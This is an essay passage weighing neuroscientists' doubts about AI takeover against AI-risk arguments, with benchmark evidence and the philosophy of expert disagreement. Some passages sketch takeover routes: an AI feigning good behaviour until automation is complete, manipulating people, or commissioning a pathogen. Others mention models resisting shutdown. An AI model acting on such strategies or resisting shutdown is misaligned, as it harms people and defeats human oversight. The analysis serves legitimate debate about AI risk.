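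They also rearranged tables about airline delays and online clicks into images and gave them to networks built for computer vision. The networks were biased toward the correct labels over random ones, although the tables look nothing like photographs. GPT-3, an early large language model, was much more likely to produce simple number sequences than complicated ones, and even untrained language models with random settings had the same tendency. If real problems tend to be simple and networks tend to find simple answers, one kind of network can be useful in many fields.

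Wolpert might reply that a preference for simplicity is still an assumption about the world, a complaint he makes about earlier work of this kind. He is right, but scientists rely on that assumption anyway. A more practical worry is that the datasets researchers collect are probably tidier than the average problem in a factory or a ministry.

### The argument from limited resources

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, supports Richards's intuition better than the theorem does. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that because any system has limited energy, memory and time, one that uses them all on a single task should beat one that spreads them over many. Training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, but it can make a network worse at each of them when they compete for its capacity.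 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold made its great advance in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers built and trained it for that. Goldfeder and colleagues do not expect a machine that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry to match the best specialist at either.

People only seem general, they argue, because we judge generality by what people can do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, yet it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better. On their account, he is good only by the standard of humans, who are bad at chess. We don't notice how narrow our abilities are because we can't easily imagine the tasks outside them.

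Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis thinks the brain is extremely general in a more modest sense, since it could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people's time, memory and data are finite, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

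I find it hard to see how either answer could reassure anyone who fears a takeover, because programming, persuasion, business and weapons design all lie within the narrow range of tasks humans can do. Goldfeder and colleagues want to build superhuman adaptable intelligence instead of AGI, but this is not obviously safer, and an AI-risk researcher could accept everything they say about it and worry just as much. They define it as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks beyond those. They also allow that a broad system might match a specialist if it contained specialised parts and sent each problem to the right one.

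### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes thinks Richards was picturing the wrong kind of machine. Someone who hears "an AI that can fold proteins" may imagine a tool like AlphaFold, which takes a description of a protein and returns its shape. That tool couldn't also direct traffic. But if a machine as general as a competent person were asked to fold a protein and didn't know how, it would download AlphaFold. If AlphaFold didn't exist, it would read the papers and textbooks and start inventing it.

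Byrnes then rewrites Richards's list so that the machine has to build a system for folding proteins, a system for managing traffic, and so on. The finished systems have little in common, but understanding a problem and designing something to solve it may be much the same work each time. Byrnes imagines giving the young John von Neumann, a famously versatile mathematician, thirty years, a large computer and the whole scientific literature, and asks whether he could have built a protein-folding program, a robot traffic guard or a factory for new materials. Byrnes answers "maybe" each time, which is enough to show that the idea isn't absurd.

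A machine would also have advantages that von Neumann lacked. It could assign a copy of itself to each part of the project, or train a different machine for work it was bad at. Richards had similarly said that a society is good at many things because its members specialise, but he wondered whether an AI that worked this way should be called an AGI. Byrnes would call it one. In the same interview, Richards allowed that an AI good at writing code might write other AIs that were good at other things, which is close to the machine Byrnes describes.

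The example of human research is a strong reply to the claim that specialisation makes a very capable machine impossible. Human research as a whole already covers every science without violating any theorem, so a machine or group of machines that did the same work would not violate one either. The system's abilities would not depend on what people called it.

The reply is weaker as a forecast. Byrnes assumes that skill at solving new problems is mostly one ability that carries over from field to field, which is close to what Richards doubts. The von Neumann thought experiment is a poor test of this assumption, since it is imaginary and he was exceptional. Real inventors also depend on technicians, unpublished failures, and years of handling the material. Byrnes also estimates that a machine could think 100 times faster than a person, taking computer chips to be 10 million times faster than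 the brain and supposing that engineers are 100,000 times worse than nature at making the parts work in parallel. The 100,000 figure is a guess, and a machine that thinks quickly must still wait for a cell culture to grow.

He also expects that somebody will build such a machine, because the science is interesting and nobody can permanently stop everyone on earth from pursuing it. That is plausible over a long enough period, but it doesn't establish when, so Richards could accept it and still think the machine is too distant to deserve much attention now.

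### The cortex and the body

In IEEE Spectrum's *What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn From the Neocortex*, Hawkins names three things he considers essential to intelligence and largely missing from today's AI. The first is learning by rewiring, which lets a brain pick up something new after a few glances, without retraining everything else or forgetting what it knew. The second is sparse representations, in which only a few of the available neurons are active at once. The third is embodiment, by which he means learning about the world through movement.

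On his theory, someone who runs a finger around a coffee cup learns what each spot feels like and where it is on the cup. The brain stores each sensation at a location in a reference frame, a kind of coordinate system attached to the object. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes an attempt to build machines on this theory, the first of which is called Monty. The paper extends reference frames to environments and even abstract concepts, and presents the project's principles as fundamentally different from those of deep learning. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) describes Monty's basic part, a learning module that is modelled on a column of the cortex and learns about objects by moving and sensing.

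If Hawkins is right, a deep network may recognise a cup in a million photographs without having the kind of model that a child gets from picking one up, and more photographs might not fix that. But even if the cortex uses reference frames, other mechanisms might do the same job, and the networks behind today's language models borrow little from the brain. Hawkins is also trying to supply what he thinks is missing, and if he succeeds, the limit will no longer apply. His argument therefore gives reason to doubt that a particular approach will lead to advanced AI, but little reason to doubt that advanced AI can be built.

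Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, make the broadest case that thought depends on the body. The 27 authors include Richards, Hawkins and LeCun, and also Bengio, who fears AI far more than those three do. The group writes that animals have been evolving ways to sense and move for over 500 million years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and depends on those older skills. They add that a computer could beat anyone at chess, but no machine could reliably fetch the set from a shelf, lay out the pieces and move them. Nor could any machine build a nest, forage for berries or care for young.

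They trace much of AI's unreliability to this. A program could learn to play a video game better than people and then fail badly when someone changed a few pixels. A self-driving car might treat an empty plastic bag as a dangerous obstacle because it had no concept of a plastic bag. They think language models were weak at cause and effect and physical common sense because the models had no experience of the world.

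To measure progress, they proposed an embodied Turing test. Alan Turing's original test asks whether a judge can tell a machine from a person in conversation. In the embodied version, an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, or an artificial squirrel jump through trees, either as a robot or in a simulation. In 2022 no AI system was close to passing.

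They also compared energy use. Training GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts and could run for about 5,700 years on that much energy. This difference is a good reason to study brains, but it limits what machines can do only if nobody will pay for the electricity.

The argument assumes that engineers must develop these abilities in the order evolution did, which is doubtful. Machines could play chess and Go and converse fluently before any robot could forage, as the paper notes. A machine may also do great harm without a body; the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need one. Even if the argument is correct, it is only partly reassuring. Zador and colleagues think most of the work lies in matching the perceptual and motor abilities of animals, and that the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be considerably smaller. A good artificial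 mouse would then be a reason to expect human-level intelligence fairly soon.

### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

Even a very capable machine would have to do something in the physical world to kill everyone. In their Noema essay, Richards and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, and ask how it could cause our extinction. They say that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the climate or habitat. They argue that none of these applies to current AI, and that each would give people a chance to intervene before it did. They call these chances checkpoints.

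They argued that AI does not compete with us for resources because people supply its resources by mining the metals, building the power plants and chip factories, and laying the cables. A superintelligent machine would presumably see this and try to preserve us, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. They also argued that AI cannot hunt us unless somebody gives it control of weapons of mass destruction, which would be alarming even if the AI were stupid. On climate, they considered AI's emissions tiny compared with those of construction and transport, and noted that people decide how many data centres to build.

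The list of three routes to extinction comes from species that could not plan. A machine that designed a disease and paid somebody to make it would not be hunting in any ordinary sense, and it wouldn't need command of a national arsenal. Richards and colleagues consider the possibility that AI could manipulate people into building or deploying things for it. They recommend teaching people about AI and developing tools against manipulation, as companies do against fraudulent emails. That advice may help against today's scams, but it is a weak defence against the AI they agree to imagine, which is better than humans at almost any cognitive task. Their list also leaves out the possibility that people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

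Dependence is a better argument, and it is true for now that AI systems can't maintain themselves. But a machine could depend on people without needing all of them or needing them to be in charge. Farmers, for example, depend on cattle that have little control over how they are treated. Dependence would also give a machine with long-term plans a reason to encourage automation and to behave well until the automation was complete.

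Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligent AI might decide humans were superfluous in a fully automated economy, where mining, shipping, power and chip-making all ran without people. They think such an economy is a long way off because robotics advances much more slowly than software, and they expect each major step towards it to serve as a warning. But each step would also look like an ordinary business decision. A company automates a mine to save money, and its competitors then have to follow. Nobody has agreed how much automation would be too much. The warnings would help only if somebody was watching for them, recognised them and had the power to stop the next step.

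How much time the checkpoints allow also depends on who is right about specialisation. If AI that is good at software stays bad at everything else, robots will probably keep improving slowly. If Byrnes is right, the same AI could help design the robots, which would leave less time to respond to a warning.

### Where the claims stand in late 2026

Several of these claims make testable predictions, and some have held up poorly. Zador and colleagues wrote in 2022 that AI systems often struggle in novel situations, and Goldfeder and colleagues want to judge intelligence by how fast a system learns new tasks. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, is a reasonable test of both abilities. Humans can solve all of its environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored about half a percent. By September, OpenAI's newest model had scored 62.7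 percent, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The same model scored 99.9 percent on the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. That harness used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as it works. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair one for comparing models and does not claim the model is an AGI. Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can't cope with novelty. But the test consists of puzzles on a screen, and a good score doesn't show that a model would cope with a new job or an unfamiliar kitchen.

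The gap between the two scores is also relevant to Hawkins's view that intelligent systems must learn continuously. Today's models still do most of their learning before anyone uses them. If better handling of context can raise a score by that much, a machine may be able to make up for part of this weakness without changing its network. It is unclear whether the same approach would work over months on a job.

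Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the errors of language models grow exponentially with the length of what they produce. If so, the models should almost always fail at long tasks. LeCun's formula for this is that a model with a chance e of making an error at each step has a (1 − e)^n chance of getting through n steps without one. With a 1 percent error rate, a model would complete 100 steps correctly 37 percent of the time, but 500 steps less than 1 percent of the time.

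METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts that length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from 2025. METR later estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. LeCun's formula assumes that any error makes the whole task fail. Under that formula, a model can complete a 10,000-step task half the time only if it makes fewer than about seven uncorrected errors per 100,000 steps. The most likely explanation for the longer tasks is that models now notice and correct many of their mistakes.

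METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, and it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Most of the tasks involve software, where a program can often check whether the work is right. A model that succeeds half the time is also far too unreliable to run a hospital.

Nobody has settled whether a general system can invent the specialised tools it needs, as Byrnes expects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents did more than Richards's view of AI as narrow tools would suggest, but less than would be expected of the young von Neumann Byrnes describes. Two cases are too few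 to show how common such results are.

The embodiment argument has held up best, though the evidence for it is less exact. METR's tasks and the ARC puzzles don't test it, because neither requires a body. In their 2026 volume, Zador, Fellous and colleagues still listed the physical world among the gaps that larger models were unlikely to close. They have argued for this view for years, and their judgment is weaker evidence than testing a robot on a fixed set of household jobs or an artificial beaver on building a dam. It does fit the prediction in the Noema essay that robotics would lag behind software. People also still run the mines and chip factories, so AI still depends on them in the way Richards and colleagues described. Their claim that full automation would give useful warning is harder to test, because they never said which developments should count as the warning.

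### When brain science is a reason for concern

Byrnes draws on the same science as the skeptics but is more worried. He agrees with Richards that the cortex learns during a lifetime by adjusting itself to reduce some measure of error, which engineers call a loss function. He estimates that well over 90 percent of the human brain's volume is devoted to this kind of learning. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is more or less fixed by the genes and supplies the innate drives that guide what the learning part learns.

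AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing for a reward. Byrnes points out that with a different reward it would have become superb at losing on purpose. He asks Richards what would happen if neuroscientists explained how the cortex learns. Engineers could then copy the learning part before anyone had worked out how to choose its drives. Byrnes complains that the neuroscientists closest to AI mostly study how the brain learns and neglect the signals that direct the learning. He urges Richards, who has studied the brainstem, to work on those signals.

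Adam Marblestone, who also co-wrote the 2022 NeuroAI paper, takes up this idea in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. He had proposed in 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specialised training signals, and he credits Byrnes with a fuller account of how they might work. Byrnes calls the fixed part of the brain the steering subsystem. Like the Judge in his review of Hawkins, it is too simple to interpret the thoughts in the learning part, so it can't be set up in advance to recognise that a person cares about the opinion of an important scientist. Yet people do feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of such a scientist.

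Byrnes's proposed solution is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict a particular response of the steering part, such as laughter or flight, from the thoughts in the learning part. A baby laughs when tickled because it detects a little danger while being basically safe. As the child grows, an assessor learns to associate more abstract situations with the same response, until the adult laughs at a joke. If shame and friendship work in a similar way, the brain has a way to attach simple drives to complicated ideas, and engineers might borrow it to give a machine some concern for people.

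Some of the biology fits Byrnes's theory, which requires a lot of inherited detail in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone cites a 2023 study which found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types lie in those regions. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so even a small brain seems to use many training signals. Young songbirds receive dopamine signals that depend on how closely a note matches the song they are copying, and the signals change when the bird sings to a mate.

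None of this proves that Thought Assessors exist. Marblestone says the theory is far from validated in its details, and he thinks testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. Byrnes doubts that language models will scale to true general intelligence and expects engineers to converge on something more like a brain. Marblestone writes that if Byrnes is wrong about this, his model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. Byrnes and the skeptics agree that today's methods are missing something important. If they are right, progress in neuroscience could supply it before anyone knows how to steer the resulting AI.

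## The case for giving neuroscientists' doubts weight

Most people cannot check Byrnes's account of the hypothalamus or tell whether a trained model would satisfy the assumptions in Thornley's proof. They may still wonder whether they should worry less because people who study the brain are not worried. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, suggested that they should in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He granted that some smart people feared AI, but wrote that those who were not worried included "most experts in artificial intelligence and most experts in human intelligence."

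Spelled out, the argument for giving such doubts weight runs roughly as follows.

1. AI-risk researchers rely on general claims about intelligence, goals and learning, such as the claim that capable systems will tend to seek resources whatever their purpose.
2. Brains are the best-studied example of general intelligence.
3. People who study brains are therefore better placed than most to notice when a general claim about intelligence is false.
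4. These people find the claims unconvincing.
5. So a layperson who hears this should become less confident in the claims.

The conclusion is modest. Someone could accept it, become somewhat less confident, and still consider AI a serious danger.

### Who ends up in each group

People who hold this view often add that most AI-risk researchers entered the field because they already found the risk plausible, so their agreement that it is plausible shows very little. Neuroscientists, they argue, chose their careers out of interest in brains and weren't hired for their opinions about AI.

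Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 1,000 students read the case for AI risk. It persuades 300 of them if it is sound and 50 if it is not, and only those who are persuaded go into the field. A survey of the field will find nearly everyone worried in either case. To learn anything from the numbers, a layperson would need to know what share of all the students were persuaded, which agreement among AI-risk researchers can't show.

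This is a good reason not to rely on how many AI-risk researchers are worried, but it doesn't apply to everyone who shares their fears. Hinton and Bengio spent decades working on neural networks before they became known for warning about them, so fear of AI didn't bring them into the field.

Selection effects also apply to the skeptics. Zador, Hawkins and Richards chose to speak publicly about AI, though their views on it were not why they became brain researchers. Magazines could find three skeptical neuroscientists whether 80 percent of the profession agreed with them or only 5 percent did. Neuroscientists with no strong opinion have little reason to write an essay, and one who became frightened of AI might move into AI-risk research and no longer be counted as a neuroscientist. Pinker cited no survey when he wrote about "most experts in human intelligence."

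The fourth premise is therefore much weaker than it looks. Its defenders can still say, correctly, that some able brain researchers have considered the risk and found the case for it unconvincing. But their argument then depends a good deal on how reliable those particular researchers are.

### Goldman's five tests

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He compares the novice to a juror who didn't see the crime but can find out whether a witness was there and had good eyesight. He suggests five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, whether other experts agree with them, how other experts rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

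A novice usually can't judge the arguments directly, because too many of the premises are technical, but can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman treats this as a fallible sign that the first expert knows more. By this test, the AI-risk researchers have done better than the neuroscientists. Russell turned Zador's force field into an example of the problem, and Zador eventually conceded that alignment was unsolved. Byrnes answered both Hawkins and Richards at length and within their own field. The best replies to the AI-risk researchers have come from Thorstad, a philosopher, so they support the skeptical conclusion but not the argument for deferring to neuroscientists.

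Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only show that someone is a practised debater. In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks AI has roughly a one in five chance of wiping out humanity, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander agreed, but said he had wanted to watch Pinker squirm. A novice is probably better off reading the two men's letters, since both had time to check their facts.

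### When agreement adds nothing

It seems obvious that ten experts should count for more than one, but Goldman shows that they may not. Let H be the claim that an AI takeover is very unlikely, and let X and Y stand for two experts each believing it. Their joint likelihood ratio is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The first bracket is what the novice learns from the first expert. The second is what the other expert adds.

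Suppose the first expert would believe H with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false, which gives a ratio of 2. If the second expert has an 80 percent chance of agreeing with the first whether or not H is true, the second bracket is 0.8 / 0.8, or 1, and the combined ratio is still 2. If the second expert is equally reliable and reaches a view independently, the second bracket is also 2, and the combined ratio is 4. Goldman's example of an expert who only follows another is a guru's disciple who believes whatever the guru believes, and a thousand such followers are no better evidence than the guru alone.

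In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he argues that Goldman's principle is not generally true and that Goldman's proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Following someone can take judgment. If a doctor adopts a colleague's diagnoses only when he has examined the patient properly, her agreement adds some evidence, because she is more likely to follow him when he is right. The formula allows for this, since the second bracket is then greater than 1. But a novice rarely knows how someone came to agree.

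The skeptical neuroscientists don't all follow one leader, but some of them have worked together. Zador wrote his essay with LeCun, Richards suspected that LeCun shared his intuition about specialisation, and all three worked with Hawkins on the 2022 NeuroAI paper. Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction* offers a more independent view. In it, another neuroscientist discusses a story about a computer that hates humanity, and mainly asks what would motivate such a machine and whether thought alone would lead to action without even basic emotions. Zador is puzzled by something similar, which suggests that the reaction comes naturally to people who study brains. AI-risk researchers are not fully independent of each other either, since many of them learned the arguments from the same few writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

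A novice might look instead to the much larger group of people who work on AI. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his readers about the 2023 extinction statement, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2023) cites his colleague Chris Manning's view that a "large, quiet majority" of the AI community does not share the fears of a loud minority. If Manning is right, that deserves some weight, but people who stay quiet don't explain their reasons. Engineers who have never looked into the question would probably be unworried whether or not the danger was real, and Field found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned.

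Surveys may not represent this majority well either. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that one well-known survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. The people who do answer may be more worried than average, or just more willing to respond to unsolicited requests.

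Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) reports that 76 percent of 475 AI researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. This supports Hawkins and Zador on what today's methods lack. But the question was about one route to advanced AI, not whether advanced AI would be dangerous, and Byrnes could have given the same answer.

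### Credentials and interests

Goldman counts degrees, posts and prizes as ratings by other experts, because established people in a field award them to those who have mastered its methods and basic facts. By that measure both groups are distinguished, and neither has the advantage at the very top, since LeCun shared his Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Hawkins is harder to rate this way. He started in the semiconductor industry and, according to Dementia Researcher, became interested in brain theory after reading a 1979 article by Francis Crick. His best rating may come from Byrnes, who accepts much of his theory of the neocortex but rejects his conclusions about risk. On the skeptics' side, Ng wrote that he greatly respected Hinton and Bengio but could not see how AI could cause extinction, and he arranged to talk to people who might explain it.

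A credential is evidence of expertise only in the subject it covers. A critic could accuse Zador of epistemic trespassing when he moves from neural circuits to AI safety. Nathan Ballantyne uses that term for experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack expertise.

The same limit applies to people who build AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that the press assumed the people making the technology must know best. Marcus, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), is more careful, and thinks Coxon was in a position to say what people at the companies believe but that some of his other claims were speculative or outside his expertise. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the RAND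 Corporation, told the Los Angeles Times (*No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, 2026) that extinction forecasts are "better understood as prophecies" because they all depend on critical assumptions nobody can test. If Vermeer is right, nobody is qualified to forecast extinction. But anyone confident that extinction won't happen would find it hard to avoid untestable assumptions too, and Vermeer and his colleagues had also written that the threat "cannot be ruled out."

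Experts' interests are easier for a layperson to find out about, and they can affect conclusions even when nobody lies. Goldman describes a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies.

When LeCun dismissed the takeover scenario in 2019, he worked for Facebook, which had an obvious interest in avoiding regulation. The Brookings article discloses that Meta, Facebook's parent company, donates to the institution, but says donations did not influence the findings. Hawkins has a different stake. His company works to understand the brain, and he told Jiemian News' *‘AI will not destroy humanity’* that anyone who wants to build truly intelligent machines must start there. Zador has less to gain from calling a takeover unlikely. A brain researcher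 does benefit if funders believe that AI needs neuroscience, but that would bias his view of what AI lacks more than his view of whether it would be dangerous.

AI-risk researchers have interests too, since their grants and reputations depend on other people taking the risk seriously. Ball goes further and argues that the AI industry itself has promoted the story of extinction, which flatters the industry by implying that its creations took special genius. The Los Angeles Times mentions press reports that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's sale of shares warned of "existential risks to humanity." Companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves if investors sue, though Ball might see more self-promotion in this warning.

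An AI company can benefit from seeming powerful and from seeming safe, so its interests could explain almost anything its employees say. Behaviour that costs someone money is more informative. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, so his warning is hard to dismiss as loyalty to an employer. Zador has no comparable conflict of interest. By this test, an academic neuroscientist is at least as credible as most AI-risk researchers, and more credible than people on either side who work for AI companies.

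### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Today only an astronomer could say whether it is true, but on the day anyone there will be able to check. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something other people don't.

Nobody can have a track record of predicting human extinction, so a novice has to judge experts by their predictions on related questions. Alexander accuses Pinker of having thought it implausible, at each new version of GPT since 2019, that AI would get much more intelligent. Pinker has conceded part of this. In an open letter to Alexander, he admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not expect companies to release them so recklessly, according to IT之家's Chinese report on the letter, *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026).

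In November 2026, Pinker pointed out in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that Alexander, one of his opponents, had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario that ends with AI killing almost everyone, and that 2027 was about six weeks away. He is right that dated forecasts should be tested. But the killing in the scenario happens in mid-2030, and its authors described 2027 as their single most likely year while their median estimates were later, so the forecast had not yet failed.

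The skeptical neuroscientists' own predictions are harder to score. Hawkins told Jiemian News that chatbots would get better at imitating human language but remain limited in what they understand. No exam result could refute this, because he could always say that the machine had passed without understanding. Skeptics of all kinds can point to the many doomsday warnings that came to nothing, but those failures don't give the skeptics a record of successful predictions.

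### Whether brains are a good guide to machines

A neuroscientist who has always been right about brains might still be a poor judge of machines. Goldman imagines someone sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while a stranger describes the passing traffic. The listener has some reason to believe the stranger until he opens his eyes and sees that the stranger is wearing a blindfold. AI-risk researchers could say that neuroscientists are in the stranger's position, because they study brains, which evolved and are part of a body, while the danger comes from systems that engineers train on computers.

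Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that refuting a claim about all kinds of intelligence doesn't require knowing about every kind. If someone says that any intelligent thing will want to dominate others, one intelligent animal that doesn't is enough to refute it. Pinker wrote in 2018 that fearing a superintelligent robot made no more sense than worrying that jet planes, having outflown eagles, would swoop down and seize our cattle. Someone who knows about eagles can explain that they hunt because they are predators, not because they fly.

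That person would have been right about the cattle, but would not have learned from eagles that aircraft would one day bomb cities. So the third premise holds for one kind of mistake, which is believing that intelligence brings a will to dominate. AI-risk researchers mostly don't make that mistake.

The second premise has also become weaker since 2019, when brains were the only working example of anything like general intelligence. LeCun now denies that even human intelligence is general, though defenders of the premise could answer that it is still the most general kind we know well. A bigger problem is that researchers can now experiment on machines directly. Schlatter and colleagues investigated why some models resisted shutdown by changing the instructions and running the test again. Neuroscientists can't do the same with people, because they can't return a person to exactly the same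 state before changing a sentence of the instructions.

Neuroscientists know a great deal about how a brain that learns for itself stays tied to the drives it was born with, which is relevant to AI misalignment. If they found that animals' learned goals hardly ever drift from those drives, and could explain why, their doubts about misalignment would deserve considerably more weight. Zador's and Hawkins's public arguments are mainly about where drives come from, while this finding would have to be about what happens to them afterwards.

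## The case for discounting doubts from outside the field

One objection is that an AI takeover is mostly not a question about brains, even if neuroscientists know a great deal about drives. On this view, Zador and Hawkins are good scientists commenting on somebody else's subject, and a layperson should discount what they say about it. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne makes the general form of this objection in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), where he argues that we should doubt the judgment of "trespassers", people who have moved outside the field where they are competent.

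One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for opposing nuclear weapons. Pauling later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested these claims and found no such benefits, he accused them of fraud and careless science. Companies that made vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign. Pauling was presumably just as intelligent when he was wrong about vitamins as when he was right about chemistry, so a critic of Zador or Hawkins doesn't have to deny that they are brilliant.

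### Ballantyne's defences, applied to the skeptics

Ballantyne treats a field as a set of questions, which can be very narrow. Its experts have enough evidence to answer those questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. They can still be wrong. Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken.

The boundary is easy to see when a chemist prescribes vitamins. But many questions, which Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, require several fields at once. Explaining the extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, for example, requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Someone who knows only one of these fields, and knows that the others matter, has a reason to be less confident even if their own argument still looks good to them. The way they reached their answer is unreliable, whatever caused the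 extinction.

Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer, one of which is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute. He says this himself about astrology, whose practitioners have skills he lacks but no reliable method. LeCun came close to saying it about AI-risk research when he compared the debate to an argument about the sex of angels. Ballantyne warns that outsiders can easily call a field worthless, but usually have to learn a good deal about it to know whether they are right.

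Trespassers might also defend themselves by claiming that their own evidence settles the question. Ballantyne asks why, if it does, informed people are still arguing. Zador and LeCun's argument from evolution plainly didn't settle the question, since Zador himself made concessions after Russell replied.

Ballantyne expects the most common defence to be that skills carry over from one field to another. They sometimes do, as in a 1941 experiment in which boys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Those who had first learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit the target after the experimenters changed its depth. But in a later study, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve a puzzle about warfare with the same structure. Skills can also carry over when they shouldn't. When researchers told middle-school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and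 asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number.

Samuel Wineburg asked historians and high-school students to explain the Battle of Lexington from documents that contradicted each other. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other subjects still did better than the students. This study may be the closest parallel to the neuroscientists' case. Zador and Richards study learning in brains and also work on AI, so they are probably in the position of the other historians when they judge what training does to a machine's goals. They are closer to the students when they judge whether a company would notice a break-in. This is a reason to discount their opinions by different amounts on different questions, and rarely to dismiss them entirely.

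Ballantyne concludes that trespassers should usually either learn the other field or give confident answers only to narrower questions. He allows experts to say what would follow if another field established something. Thornley's proof about shutdown buttons has this form, since it shows what an agent would do if six assumptions held. Zador could likewise say with confidence that intelligence doesn't make animals want to dominate each other, and leave the implications for machines to others. Ballantyne's argument supports discounting trespassers' views, but he doesn't say how much confidence they should lose.

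Ballantyne also suspects that nobody can answer most important questions without trespassing on another field. He advises against doing it alone, because an answer becomes more reasonable once an expert in the other field has tested it. The 2019 essay looks better by this standard, since Zador wrote it with LeCun, one of the most eminent people in machine learning. But Ballantyne admits that an outsider may not be able to tell whether a collaborator is representative of a field, and LeCun was not representative even of the three people who shared his Turing Award.

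Others are more lenient about trespassing. *Friend or Foe?* (2024) cites significant scientific discoveries that depended on people from outside the field. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers think, but must also know when to defer, and to whom. Zador's behaviour in the 2019 debate fits this description fairly well. He entered a subject outside his field, argued with someone who had thought about it for longer, and conceded some points.

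### DiPaolo's account

Ballantyne's principle applies to experts who recognise that they have left their field. Pauling apparently didn't, and Ballantyne predicts that many trespassers won't, because people who know little about a subject are often bad at noticing how little they know. Joshua DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, argues that a good account of trespassing must explain what is wrong even in these cases, and why it matters that the trespasser is an expert in something. He answers that trespassers abuse their authority as experts and neglect the vulnerability of novices, who depend on experts because they can't check claims for themselves.

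The two accounts point to faults in different parts of the 2019 essay. Ballantyne's applies to the conclusion that AI would be safe, which the authors couldn't reach from their own fields. DiPaolo's applies best to the words "To a neuroscientist," since most readers of Scientific American can't tell whether neuroscience settles the question. Zador had much less opportunity to abuse his authority when he later argued with Russell, because Russell could answer back.

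The same complaint can apply to people who warn about AI. If a television presenter asks a famous engineer whether humanity will survive, the audience may assume that knowing how to build neural networks qualifies the engineer to answer.

DiPaolo's account is about what experts owe to novices, and an expert can abuse authority while saying something true. The account gives a layperson a reason to ignore the expert's credential, but the expert's argument may still be good.

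### Which fields the dispute needs

Whether AI will take over is as hybridized a question as any of Ballantyne's examples. Most of the smaller questions it breaks down into still take expertise from more than one field to answer.

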